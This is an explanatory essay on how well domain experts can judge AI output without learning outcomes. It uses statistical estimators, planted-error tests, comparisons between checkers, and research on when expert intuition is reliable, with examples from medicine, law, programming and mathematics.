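# Domain expertise as a partial substitute for outcome feedback in judging AI output

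## What is outcome feedback, and why do users of AI often lack it?

Outcome feedback is information learned after a decision about whether the output behind it was correct. A person who follows an AI system's advice gets this feedback when, for example, a biopsy result comes back or a program crashes. People now bring medical questions, programming tasks, legal research and drafts of prose to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and often never learn whether the answer was correct. They can then judge it only from the text and what they know about the subject. How well that knowledge can substitute for outcome feedback is an open question in each of these fields.

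Suppose a woman finds a lump in her breast and then gets a normal mammogram. She asks a chatbot whether she needs further tests. It replies, fluently and calmly, that a normal mammogram rules out cancer and that she can wait for her next routine screening. She shows the reply to her doctor. The lump is malignant, but neither of them knows this, and if both accept the reply, they won't find out for months.

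Mammograms miss some cancers, so a lump that a doctor can feel needs further examination even when the mammogram is normal. Gordon Schiff, a Boston physician who studies diagnostic error, describes the mistake of relying on a normal mammogram in such cases in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Gordon Schiff, MD* (2018), an interview on a US patient-safety site. A doctor who remembers this can reject the reply without knowing whether the woman has cancer.

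This case is made up, but delays that long do happen. Schiff told PSNet about a patient of his with a lung nodule. He ordered a CT scan, nobody alerted him to the worrying result, and he found it only when she came to the clinic six months later. Physicians Insurance's *Safe Practices for Diagnostic Results* describes a similar case, in which a patient diagnosed with pneumonia heard nothing about a lesion on the scan and returned six months later with cancer. Neither case involved AI.

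### Basic terms

The doctor's objection to the chatbot's reply is a domain check, a test of an output against knowledge of the field. A programmer does one by running a function on an empty list and seeing it fail, and a lawyer does one by reading a cited case and finding that the court never decided the point. Domain expertise is the trained knowledge and practice behind such checks, which is distinct from skill at using AI. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction between domain experts, whose background lets them judge the accuracy of outputs, and oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures.

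The patient has no such test. She can see that the reply reads well and sounds confident. These are surface cues, which anyone can judge without knowing the field. Length, formatting and the presence of citations are others. Stein argues in *When the Machine Is Usually Right* that people outside their own field rely on such cues instead of evaluating the content, so a summary feels reliable because it is fluent. His essay, which credits ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM alongside him, is an opinion piece that explains the idea clearly but doesn't prove it.

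Reliance is what the two readers then do with the reply. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes it from trust. Trust is a general attitude toward the system, whereas reliance is behaviour that an observer can record case by case, as the person accepts or rejects the advice. A person may distrust a system and still have to use it. Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right.

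Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of examining the evidence oneself. It often leads to overreliance, but either can occur without the other. A doctor who skips the chart because the software has already named a disease shows automation bias even when the software is right. The woman with the lump may overrely without this bias if she has weighed everything she knows but doesn't know enough.

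*Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981), a review of psychological research on judgment, describes calibration as the degree to which people's probability judgments match observed frequencies. Applied to AI, it is the match between a person's confidence in outputs and the share of those outputs that are correct. If a well-calibrated user feels 90 percent sure of each of a hundred answers, about ninety of them are right. Doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses can be too high or too low. According to *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, an overconfident physician may stop considering alternatives too early, and an underconfident one may order unnecessary tests. Nobody can measure calibration without outcomes, because they are needed to determine what share of the answers was correct.

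### Hits and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a person checks. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker flags as wrong. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the checker flags as wrong. Suppose that a checker reads 100 AI outputs, of which 20 are wrong (the figures are only for illustration):

| | Output wrong | Output correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
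| Checker flags it | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Checker lets it pass | 6 | 72 | 78 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The hit rate here is 70 percent (14 of the 20 wrong outputs were flagged), and the false-alarm rate is 10 percent (8 of the 80 correct outputs were flagged). If the checker rejects every flagged output and accepts the rest, the 6 wrong outputs accepted are cases of overreliance, and the 8 correct outputs rejected are cases of underreliance.

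A person's skill has to be judged by the gap between the two rates, because neither means much alone. Someone who flags every output has a perfect hit rate but is no use. Someone who flags 22 outputs at random will, on average, catch four or five of the wrong ones and throw out seventeen or eighteen good ones, because random flagging picks out about 22 percent of each group.

Without outcome feedback, however, the checker sees only the right-hand column. The totals of 22 and 78 are the same for the skilled checker and the one who flags at random, so they can't be used to tell which checker produced them. A short formula links the number of flags to the AI's error rate, but only someone who already has a good idea of both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate can use it.

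### Why outcomes go unseen

People mostly consult chatbots about things they do not already know, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, so they are poorly placed to spot errors and need to see how the advice turns out. That often takes a long time. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take years to appear. When Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American attorneys how likely they were to reach a stated goal in a case set for trial, they could score the forecasts only once the cases had ended. An AI system may also be gone before users can tell whether its advice was good. OpenAI has already retired GPT-4.5, the 2025 model that Jones and colleagues used.

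Late outcomes are also hard to interpret. A job application can fail for many reasons besides the letter that a chatbot drafted. Medical outcomes are even harder to interpret, since many conditions clear up by themselves and drugs can mask the symptoms of others, so that, as Schiff told PSNet, a wrong diagnosis may never seem to matter. The doctor counts the patient's recovery as a success, and this misleading feedback is arguably more harmful than no feedback.

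In other cases somebody learns the truth, but the person who made the decision does not. Schiff gave the example of missing a spinal abscess in a patient with back pain who ends up at another hospital. He might hear of it only through a lawsuit. *Physicians Lack Feedback on Accuracy of Diagnoses*, a Contemporary Pediatrics news report on an article of his, quotes his description of diagnosis as a largely "open-loop system", in which clinicians have no systematic way to learn the results.

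Ambulance crews are an extreme example because their part in a case ends at the hospital door. In *The urgent need for patients’ diagnoses and outcome feedback*, Kästner, Lücker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 428 emergency medical staff in Germany. Nearly a third received no feedback on their work. Among emergency physicians, 57 percent heard at least occasionally how a patient's treatment had continued, compared with 14 to 29 percent in the non-physician groups. Of those who heard anything, 93 percent found out by asking hospital staff. The percentages are rough because respondents chose to take part and most worked in one northeastern state, but Kästner and colleagues attribute the lack of feedback to a general cause, which is that many separate providers share the care of a single patient. A chatbot that a patient consults at home is even further removed from those providers.

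A decision can also prevent anyone from observing the outcome needed to check it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working as a student for a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether software could improve on its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan and the software predicted default, the repayment record showed who was right. But when an officer had refused a loan that the software would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, list medical diagnosis as one of the areas where it arises.

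Accepting or rejecting an AI's output can itself prevent the user from learning whether that decision was right. A programmer who discards a suggested function never runs it, so she never discovers that it would have worked. She does learn about some of the faulty functions she accepts, because they crash. In the case of the lump, the user loses feedback by accepting the reply that no further test is necessary, since only a further test could show that the reply was wrong.

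Acting on a judgment can even produce the outcome that seems to confirm it. Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and serves those customers better. They would tip well whether or not he had any insight, because better service encourages better tips. To test his judgment, he would have to serve some of the promising customers badly, at a cost to his income. An employer who gives the best training to the recruits an AI ranked highest has the same problem, because the training could help them succeed even if the ranking was poor.

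Finally, there may be no outcome to wait for. Jones and colleagues mention historical, interpersonal and political questions that nobody decisively settles. Medicine has some such questions too. Schiff asks whether he should have felt an enlarged spleen three weeks before a patient's lymphoma was found, and how anyone could now know that it was enlarged then.

### From code to prose

Programming has the quickest feedback of the four fields. Code that will not run fails within seconds, and the user needs no expertise to see it. But a program that runs can still be wrong for an input that nobody has tried, and its author may not find out until a year later, if ever. The small-business owner in Stein's essay has a spreadsheet with AI-written formulas that he does not fully understand. Every cell shows a number, but nothing indicates whether the number is right.

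In medicine there is usually a right answer, such as whether a patient has a tumour, but it often emerges late and in someone else's files. In law, a lawyer can check in minutes whether a cited case exists, before anyone relies on it, but it is harder to find out whether a contract clause is enforceable. Stein describes an office worker who asks an AI assistant about a clause's enforceability, skims the confident answer and sends an email based on it. A court will rule on the clause only if the parties have a dispute and don't settle it, so the worker may never learn whether the answer was good.

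Writing is an extreme case because, apart from factual errors such as a wrong date, there is no fixed answer to whether a paragraph is good. Two competent editors can disagree about it without either being wrong. Calculating a hit rate for spotting bad prose therefore requires a substitute for a correct answer, such as the agreement of a panel, and the result depends on who is on the panel.

Outcome feedback varies nearly as much within each field as between fields, so the particular question matters more than the profession. This variation also poses a problem for using expertise as a substitute for feedback. Users need expertise most where outcomes are missing, and can manage with less where outcomes are quick and clear. But without outcomes, it is hardest to show that an expert's judgment is sound, especially since experts generally need good feedback to become reliable.

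### Judging one output and judging the system

Expertise might serve two tasks. It could help someone decide whether a particular output is correct, or how far to trust the system in general, and so whether to use it and how much to check its work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division in its framework for human oversight. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a designer tracks the system's performance over many cases, looking for drift (change over time), and may retrain the system if it appears.

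A user can know how often an AI is right without being able to tell which of its answers are wrong. Suppose she knows that it is right 80 percent of the time and therefore feels 80 percent sure of every answer. She is perfectly calibrated, but she cannot pick out any of the 20 wrong answers in the table because she knows only about the system as a whole. To do better, she would need high confidence in the right answers and low confidence in the wrong ones. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) treats this calibration at the level of the single prediction as a separate problem.

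People without domain knowledge tend to judge AI output by facts about the system. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to ordinary users, one participant said they couldn't judge a medical analysis even if the AI showed how it had reached its decision. Most participants wanted to know the system's stated accuracy, and some considered the size of the dataset behind it. Stated accuracy is in effect outcome feedback that developers have collected on test cases with known answers. It is useful, but the test cases may not resemble the user's own, and an accuracy figure doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

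The opposite error is to infer too much about the system from one case. Dhaliwal (2017) describes sending a patient away with a diagnosis of migraine, then learning that a colleague had found bleeding around the brain the next day. He writes that he might overreact and order scans for everyone with a headache, or underreact and blame a busy ward. A doctor who catches a chatbot in one bad mistake about mammograms could overreact or underreact to it in the same way.

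An expert can combine the two tasks by checking a series of outputs and counting the errors, but mistakes in the checking also affect the count. In the table, the checker's 22 flags are close to the true number of wrong outputs, 20, only because six missed errors and eight false alarms nearly cancel out.

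## How much can a user learn about an AI's accuracy from their own checks?

A user who checks an AI's outputs without learning how they turned out knows how many they flagged as wrong, but not how many are wrong. Health officials face the same problem when they use an unreliable screening test to estimate how many people are ill. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and worked out the correction. The correction applies just as well to a person checking AI output, if somebody knows that person's hit rate and false-alarm rate.

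### From flags to an error rate

Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *h* the user's hit rate, *f* the user's false-alarm rate and *r* the share of all outputs that the user flags. Wrong outputs make up a share *e* of the total, and the user flags a share *h* of them, which contributes *he*. Correct outputs make up the remaining 1 − *e*, and the user flags a share *f* of those. Adding the two gives

*r* = *he* + *f*(1 − *e*)

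which is the same as *r* = *f* + *e*(*h* − *f*). Subtracting *f* from both sides and dividing by *h* − *f* gives

*e* = (*r* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The checker in the earlier table had a hit rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, and it flagged 22 percent of outputs. The formula gives (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), or 20 percent, which is the true error rate.

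The formula fails when *h* equals *f*, because it then divides by zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues) explains why no other formula could do better. When the two rates are equal, a checker flags the same share of outputs however many are wrong, so the number of flags gives no information about the true error rate. This happens if the checker flags at random, or flags every long answer when long and short answers are wrong equally often. A checker who flags correct outputs more often than wrong ones does provide information, as long as both rates are known.

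### An expert and a novice

In a hypothetical example, an AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, and an expert and a novice each check 100 of its outputs. The expert flags 80 percent of the wrong outputs and 10 percent of the correct ones, while the novice flags 35 percent and 25 percent.

| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 16 | 7 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 8 | 20 |
| Total flagged | 24 | 27 |
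| Wrong outputs accepted | 4 | 13 |
| Total accepted | 76 | 73 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | about 5% | about 18% |

The novice flags more outputs than the expert but rejects 20 good ones to catch 7 bad ones. About 18 percent of the outputs the novice accepts are wrong, only slightly better than the 20 percent if they accepted everything.

The difference is larger still when the two try to estimate the AI's error rate. Even a user who knows *h* and *f* exactly will flag slightly more or fewer outputs in one batch than in the next, by chance. After *n* outputs, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is

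*r*(1 − *r*) / [*n*(*h* − *f*)²]

The numerator is the usual variance of a proportion. The denominator contains (*h* − *f*)² because the formula for *e* divides by *h* − *f*, which magnifies chance variation in the flags. To estimate *e* to within 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, 1.96 standard errors must be at most 0.05.

A user who learns the outcome of every output has, in effect, a hit rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0, and needs about 246 outputs. Relying on checks alone, the expert needs about 570 and the novice about 30,000. One outcome gives as much information as roughly 2.3 of the expert's checks or 123 of the novice's. At 20 outputs a day, the expert would finish in about a month. The novice would take about four years, and the developer would probably have replaced the AI by then. Accepting a margin of 10 points cuts each number to a quarter, but the novice would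 still need to check about 7,600 outputs.

The expert in this example may be more accurate than real experts. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), people with teaching experience checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44 percent of planted errors and had a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. At those rates, if the AI is still wrong 20 percent of the time, a user needs about 1,860 outputs, more than seven times the number needed with outcome feedback. About 13 percent of the outputs they accept would be wrong.

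### When the rates are unknown

All these numbers depend on the user knowing *h* and *f*. In practice, the formula has three unknowns, and the user can observe only the share of outputs they flag. Someone who flags 24 percent of outputs might be the expert above. They might also have a false-alarm rate of 24 percent and be checking an AI that is never wrong, or a hit rate of 24 percent and be checking one that is always wrong.

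Edwards and colleagues suggest that not knowing these rates is perhaps the largest barrier to using the estimator in epidemiology. Researchers in that field can at least try a test on people whose illness they have confirmed by other means. An AI user could calculate the rates from past outputs whose outcomes they had learned, but users rely on checks because they lack outcomes.

A user who guesses the rates wrongly can badly misjudge the AI's accuracy. Suppose a user with the rates from the teaching-video experiment believes they catch 80 percent of errors. They flag about 17 percent of outputs, so the formula gives an AI error rate of about 10 percent, half the true figure. A novice who assumes the expert's rates does worse. They would estimate an error rate of 22 percent when the true rate is 5 percent and 27 percent when it is 40 percent, so they could barely tell the two systems apart.

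Mistakes about the false-alarm rate usually matter more than mistakes about the hit rate. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, a review of statistical methods for fallible tests, make this point about disease screening. It also holds for AI output when most outputs are correct, because the false-alarm rate applies to the correct outputs and the hit rate only to the smaller group of wrong ones. If the expert underestimates their hit rate by five points, their estimate of the AI's error rate rises from 20 to about 21.5 percent, whereas underestimating their false-alarm rate by the same amount raises it to 25 percent.

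In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 percent) in an East African health study tested positive on a rapid HIV test. An earlier study had put the test's hit rate at about 94 percent and its false-alarm rate at about 3 percent. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated infection rate to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the true figure could be close to zero or above 9 percent. Most of this uncertainty arises because the earlier study included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

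The error rates must also be the same in the cases being judged as in the cases used to measure them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists this assumption as a limitation of its analysis, which measures a classifier's error rates on 164 pairs of items and applies them to 65,704. In medicine, the assumption can fail because error rates differ between groups of patients. Walter and Irwig note that the error rates of mammography may vary with age because breast tissue changes.

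The formula can give a wrong error rate for an AI whenever the developer updates the system. Suppose an update leaves the error rate at 20 percent but replaces obvious errors with subtle ones, so that the expert's hit rate drops from 0.80 to 0.50. The expert now flags 18 percent of outputs instead of 24 percent. With the old hit rate, the formula gives an error rate of 11 percent, and the expert would wrongly conclude that the update had nearly halved the error rate.

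A checker who flags nothing can learn the least about an AI's accuracy. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The developers had built the check to fail a conversation only when the chatbot stopped responding or broke a fixed rule, so bad service alone could not trigger it. With no flags, the formula can't distinguish a perfect system from a check that catches nothing, and the same is true when a user accepts everything.

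### Planting known errors

Planting errors is one way to measure a user's hit rate without waiting for outcomes. A colleague verifies a set of outputs, introduces mistakes into some of them, mixes these with the rest and counts how many of the mistakes the user flags. The colleague has to know the field well enough to write convincing mistakes, so a novice needs an expert's help to arrange the test.

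Litvak (2026) used this approach to test AI checkers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and giving the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. The best system's overall hit rate of 71 percent doesn't show that it is much weaker at catching omissions.

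Planted errors can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate, which Litvak did not measure. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which also tested an AI checker on scientific papers, used 90 planted mistakes to measure how many the checker caught. But to find out how many of its complaints were justified, the researchers had to check 316 of them by hand. A user likewise needs outputs that somebody has confirmed to be correct, and usually more of these than planted errors.

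The size of the task follows from a longer version of the variance formula, which Edwards and colleagues give for rates that are themselves estimates. If the test contains *m* outputs known to be wrong and *k* known to be correct, the variance becomes

[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *e*²*h*(1 − *h*)/*m* + (1 − *e*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*k*] / (*h* − *f*)²

For the illustrative expert, the last term is nine times the middle one when *m* and *k* are equal. Even with unlimited checks of ordinary outputs, the expert would need a test of about 320 outputs, roughly 80 wrong and 240 correct, to estimate the AI's error rate to within 5 percentage points. The expert could estimate it equally well directly from 246 outcomes of the AI's ordinary work.

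Planting errors is therefore worthwhile mainly when test cases are easier to get than outcomes, or when the user can reuse the results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), which concerns AI systems that grade other AI systems, notes that a checker's measured rates can in principle carry over from one model to another. The checker must perform equally well on both models, which is doubtful if the new one makes different kinds of mistakes.

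The planted errors must also resemble real ones, and Litvak says it is unknown whether his do. The choice of planted errors can greatly change the estimate of the AI's accuracy. In the teaching-video experiment, each planted error was a false rating at least two points away from the AI's original one on a five-point scale. The checkers caught 29 percent of the errors that were two points off and 55 percent of those four points off. Someone who flagged 17 percent of outputs and had a false-alarm rate of 10 percent would infer an AI error rate of about 37 percent from the lower hit rate and about 16 percent from the higher one. Dong and colleagues also left out errors that viewers could not identify without knowledge from outside the video. That made the test fairer, but it means we can infer little from the hit rate about how well people would catch errors that require knowledge of the subject.

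### Comparing independent checkers

The other approach needs no known answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a way to estimate the error rates of several observers who judge the same cases. The method can start by treating the majority answer on each case as provisionally correct and calculating each observer's error rates against it. It then uses those rates to revise the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to more accurate observers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. One of the paper's data sets came from five anaesthetists who had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery.

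The method works because accurate checkers react to the same errors. Suppose that two people with the illustrative expert's rates separately check the same 1,000 outputs. Each flags 240. If their flags were unrelated, both would flag about 58 of the same outputs, but in fact they both flag 136, because each catches most of the 200 wrong ones. The expert and the novice would both flag 76, not much more than the 65 that unrelated flags would produce. As a share of all outputs, the excess is

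*e*(1 − *e*)(*h*₁ − *f*₁)(*h*₂ − *f*₂)

where the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two checkers. With only two people, this reveals the product of their skills but not which of them is better. A third person makes the comparison possible, since the better checker will agree more with the third.

Walter and Irwig show that at least three checkers are needed. With one checker, the analyst has three unknowns (the AI's error rate and the checker's two rates) and only one number to work from. Two checkers give five unknowns and three numbers, and three checkers give seven of each, so the analyst can solve for all the unknowns. A second solution, with right and wrong outputs swapped, also fits the counts, and to rule it out the analyst has to assume that the checkers do better than guessing.

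In their main example, three readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining around the lungs. No definitive diagnosis was available. The method estimated that 5.4 percent of the men had the condition and that each reader detected between 64 and 77 percent of the cases. But the standard errors of those detection rates ranged from 11 to 17 percentage points because so few of the men had the condition. Someone comparing checkers of a mostly accurate AI would have the same problem, because there would be few errors to detect.

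Two checkers are enough if they examine two groups of cases with different error rates. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, applied this to two tuberculosis skin tests given in a school district, where the disease was rare, and in a sanatorium, where it was common. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 percent of tuberculosis cases. An earlier study of 362 patients with proven tuberculosis had found similar rates of 3.0 and 3.3 percent.

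Two lawyers could try the same method with an AI's answers to easy and hard legal questions. But it requires each lawyer's hit rate and false-alarm rate to be the same on both sets, and errors in answers to hard questions are probably harder to catch.

### Shared blind spots

Comparing checkers works only if their mistakes are independent, meaning that when one person misses an error, the others are no more likely to miss it. People with the same training often don't meet this condition. Walter and Irwig warn that clinicians with similar training are likely to misjudge the same patients in similar ways. Their agreement then looks like accuracy, so the method underestimates their error rates. A colleague with different training may even appear less skilled for not sharing the others' mistakes.

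The effect can be impossible to detect from the flags. Suppose the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, and half of its wrong answers rest on a misconception common to everyone in the field. Checkers flag those answers 10 percent of the time, the same rate at which they flag correct ones. They catch 80 percent of the remaining errors, independently of one another. The method will estimate that the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time and that each checker catches 80 percent of its errors, when each actually catches 45 percent. Both sets of rates produce the same pattern of flags, so adding checkers or outputs would not reveal the mistake if the new checkers shared the misconception.

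In the teaching-video experiment, one video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed DNA copying in prophase I, although it happens before meiosis begins. All 12 human raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI caught the error. The consequences are worse when an AI shares its checkers' misconception, because it then makes mistakes that they will miss. This seems most likely for misconceptions that appear often in the textbooks and websites from which both people and language models learn.

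Asking several other AI systems to check the output is easy, but their errors overlap too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges, and the Dawid–Skene method, which weights judges by their estimated error rates, recovered little of the lost information. The study counted as correct the answer that most of 100 human annotators chose, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements about ambiguous sentences.

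Newer and more accurate models still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two AI responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. The three models' errors overlapped much less with those of smaller, weaker models, which suggests that checkers should differ in more than which company made them.

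If the checkers' mistakes are not independent, their flags alone can at best narrow the AI's error rate to a range. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) makes this argument about panels of language models. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. For a user, this means finding out at least some outcomes. Someone who learns the truth about 50 randomly chosen outputs can estimate a 20 percent error rate to within about 11 points, without knowing anyone's hit rate. Matching that precision would take about 115 of the illustrative expert's checks or 6,200 of the novice's. The choice has to be random because outcomes that arrive unprompted, such as crashes, come mostly from errors that are easy to notice. About ten of the 50 outputs would be wrong. If every checker had passed several of those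 ten, the user would have evidence of a blind spot that comparing flags could not provide.

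## When is expert judgment reliable enough to replace outcomes?

Nurses in neonatal intensive care can sometimes tell that a baby is developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test comes back positive. When researchers asked a group of them how they knew, the nurses couldn't say at first, but questions about particular cases brought out a range of signs. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses had presumably learned these signs by seeing many sick babies and finding out later which were infected.

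On this view, expertise is outcome feedback that a person received earlier and stored as skill. An expert can judge a new case without knowing its outcome because she knows how similar cases turned out, at least until the skill fades through disuse. The nurses' story appears in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), by two psychologists who expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgments go wrong, and Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals who judged well under pressure. Both accepted the economist Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation brings back a memory that contains the answer.

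### Regularity and practice

Recognition of this kind requires a regular environment, where some observable signs reliably go with certain outcomes. It also requires prolonged practice with quick, unambiguous feedback, so that people can learn the signs. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and an experienced fire commander has seen many fires. A stock trader also gets plenty of quick feedback, but can't learn anything reliable from it because the share price already reflects any public information that could predict its movements. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is itself predictable. Some uncertainty is acceptable, as in poker, where good players lose many hands but their skill still improves their chances.

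Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, used differences between tasks to explain why researchers disagreed about experts. Those who found experts' decisions flawed had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Those who found experts impressive had concentrated on fields such as physics, where the objects of study are stable. Kahneman and Klein report how he sorted the occupations:

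| Experts' performance | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

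Auditors may be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe most professions have it. Even weather forecasters, who predict temperature and rain well, are less successful with hail. A job title is therefore a poor guide to whether someone can check an AI's output. A doctor might reliably catch a wrong drug dose in a chatbot's reply but be unable to judge its estimate of how long the patient will live.

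### When feedback teaches the wrong lesson

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if it gives accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked if the feedback is missing or biased. The education blog post *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Learning Spy, 2015) cites weather forecasting as his example of a kind environment, since forecasters soon see whether it rained.

*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) illustrates a wicked environment with the story of a New York hospital physician in the early 20th century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before other signs appeared. He felt each patient's tongue, which he believed revealed the disease, and his predictions were always right. But he didn't wash his hands, so he was spreading typhoid from patient to patient, and the clear feedback he got taught him to trust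 a worthless method.

A programmer can be in a similar position after asking an AI to write both a function and its tests. If the AI has misunderstood the task, the tests may contain the same error, and the faulty function will pass.

Even accurate feedback doesn't always reduce confidence. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as sure about individual candidates, an effect he named the illusion of validity.

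In a 1978 paper, Einhorn and Hogarth tried to explain why the illusion lasts. In their model, confidence depends on how often people receive positive and negative feedback and how much weight they give each. People can receive a lot of positive feedback without much skill. If the novice in the earlier example learned how the accepted outputs turned out, they would find that most were correct. That might feel like evidence of good judgment, although accepting everything would have done almost as well. The novice judged poorly by rejecting good outputs, but never sees how those would have turned out.

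### Where experts never had outcomes

If expertise is stored feedback, an expert's judgment can replace outcomes only in areas where experts have seen outcomes before. A radiologist who has compared years of scans with biopsy results has a basis for judging an AI's reading of a scan. A lawyer who has drafted hundreds of contracts, none of which reached a court, has much less basis for judging whether a court would enforce a clause written by an AI.

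But experts don't need to have observed the outcomes themselves. A doctor can reject a chatbot's claim that a normal mammogram rules out cancer even if she has never had a patient whose mammogram missed one. She learned about such cases from people who traced them and published what they found. Much of what professionals learn from textbooks is based on other people's outcome feedback.

Other checks depend on reasoning more than on past cases. Kahneman and Klein discuss a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents. The bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so adding the prices shows that the answer is wrong. Yet about half of the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT gave that answer, and up to 90 percent did at less selective ones. A check like this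 doesn't need a history of feedback to be reliable, but it only helps people who do it.

People can also recognise good answers that they couldn't have found themselves. Weaker chess grandmasters can see that a great player's move is right once someone explains it to them. So an expert may be able to check AI work that is better than her own, provided she can follow the reasoning. The lack of past outcomes matters most for judgments that rest on an overall impression, such as whether a settlement offer is sensible.

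### Errors that experts have not met before

Stored feedback also helps most with errors that resemble those an expert has already seen, and an AI's errors may be different. For example, a senior lawyer who has reviewed junior colleagues' memos for twenty years might have learned to look closely at passages with clumsy sentences or untidy citations, because these often appeared where the writer had not understood the law. A chatbot can write just as smoothly when it is wrong, so this habit would direct her attention away from some of its worst mistakes.

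In early 2026, 11 mathematicians ran First Proof, a test of ten unpublished research problems. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems in the organisers' own trial, but only two held up under expert review. Expert knowledge was clearly valuable there, but experts had more trouble with a later set of proofs from OpenAI. The company said, based on expert feedback, that six were very likely correct, but other mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of them.

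The difficulty is greater when experts can barely follow the output. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed it was correct but had learned little from it, and one said it was "not written for humans". OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

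A computer check can replace some of the expert's work, but somebody still has to confirm that it applies to the right argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two versions didn't match. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, so the mismatch is probably not fatal, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Computer checking may still be safer than reading alone. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI released another 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October and has since withdrawn three, all of which lacked Lean proofs.

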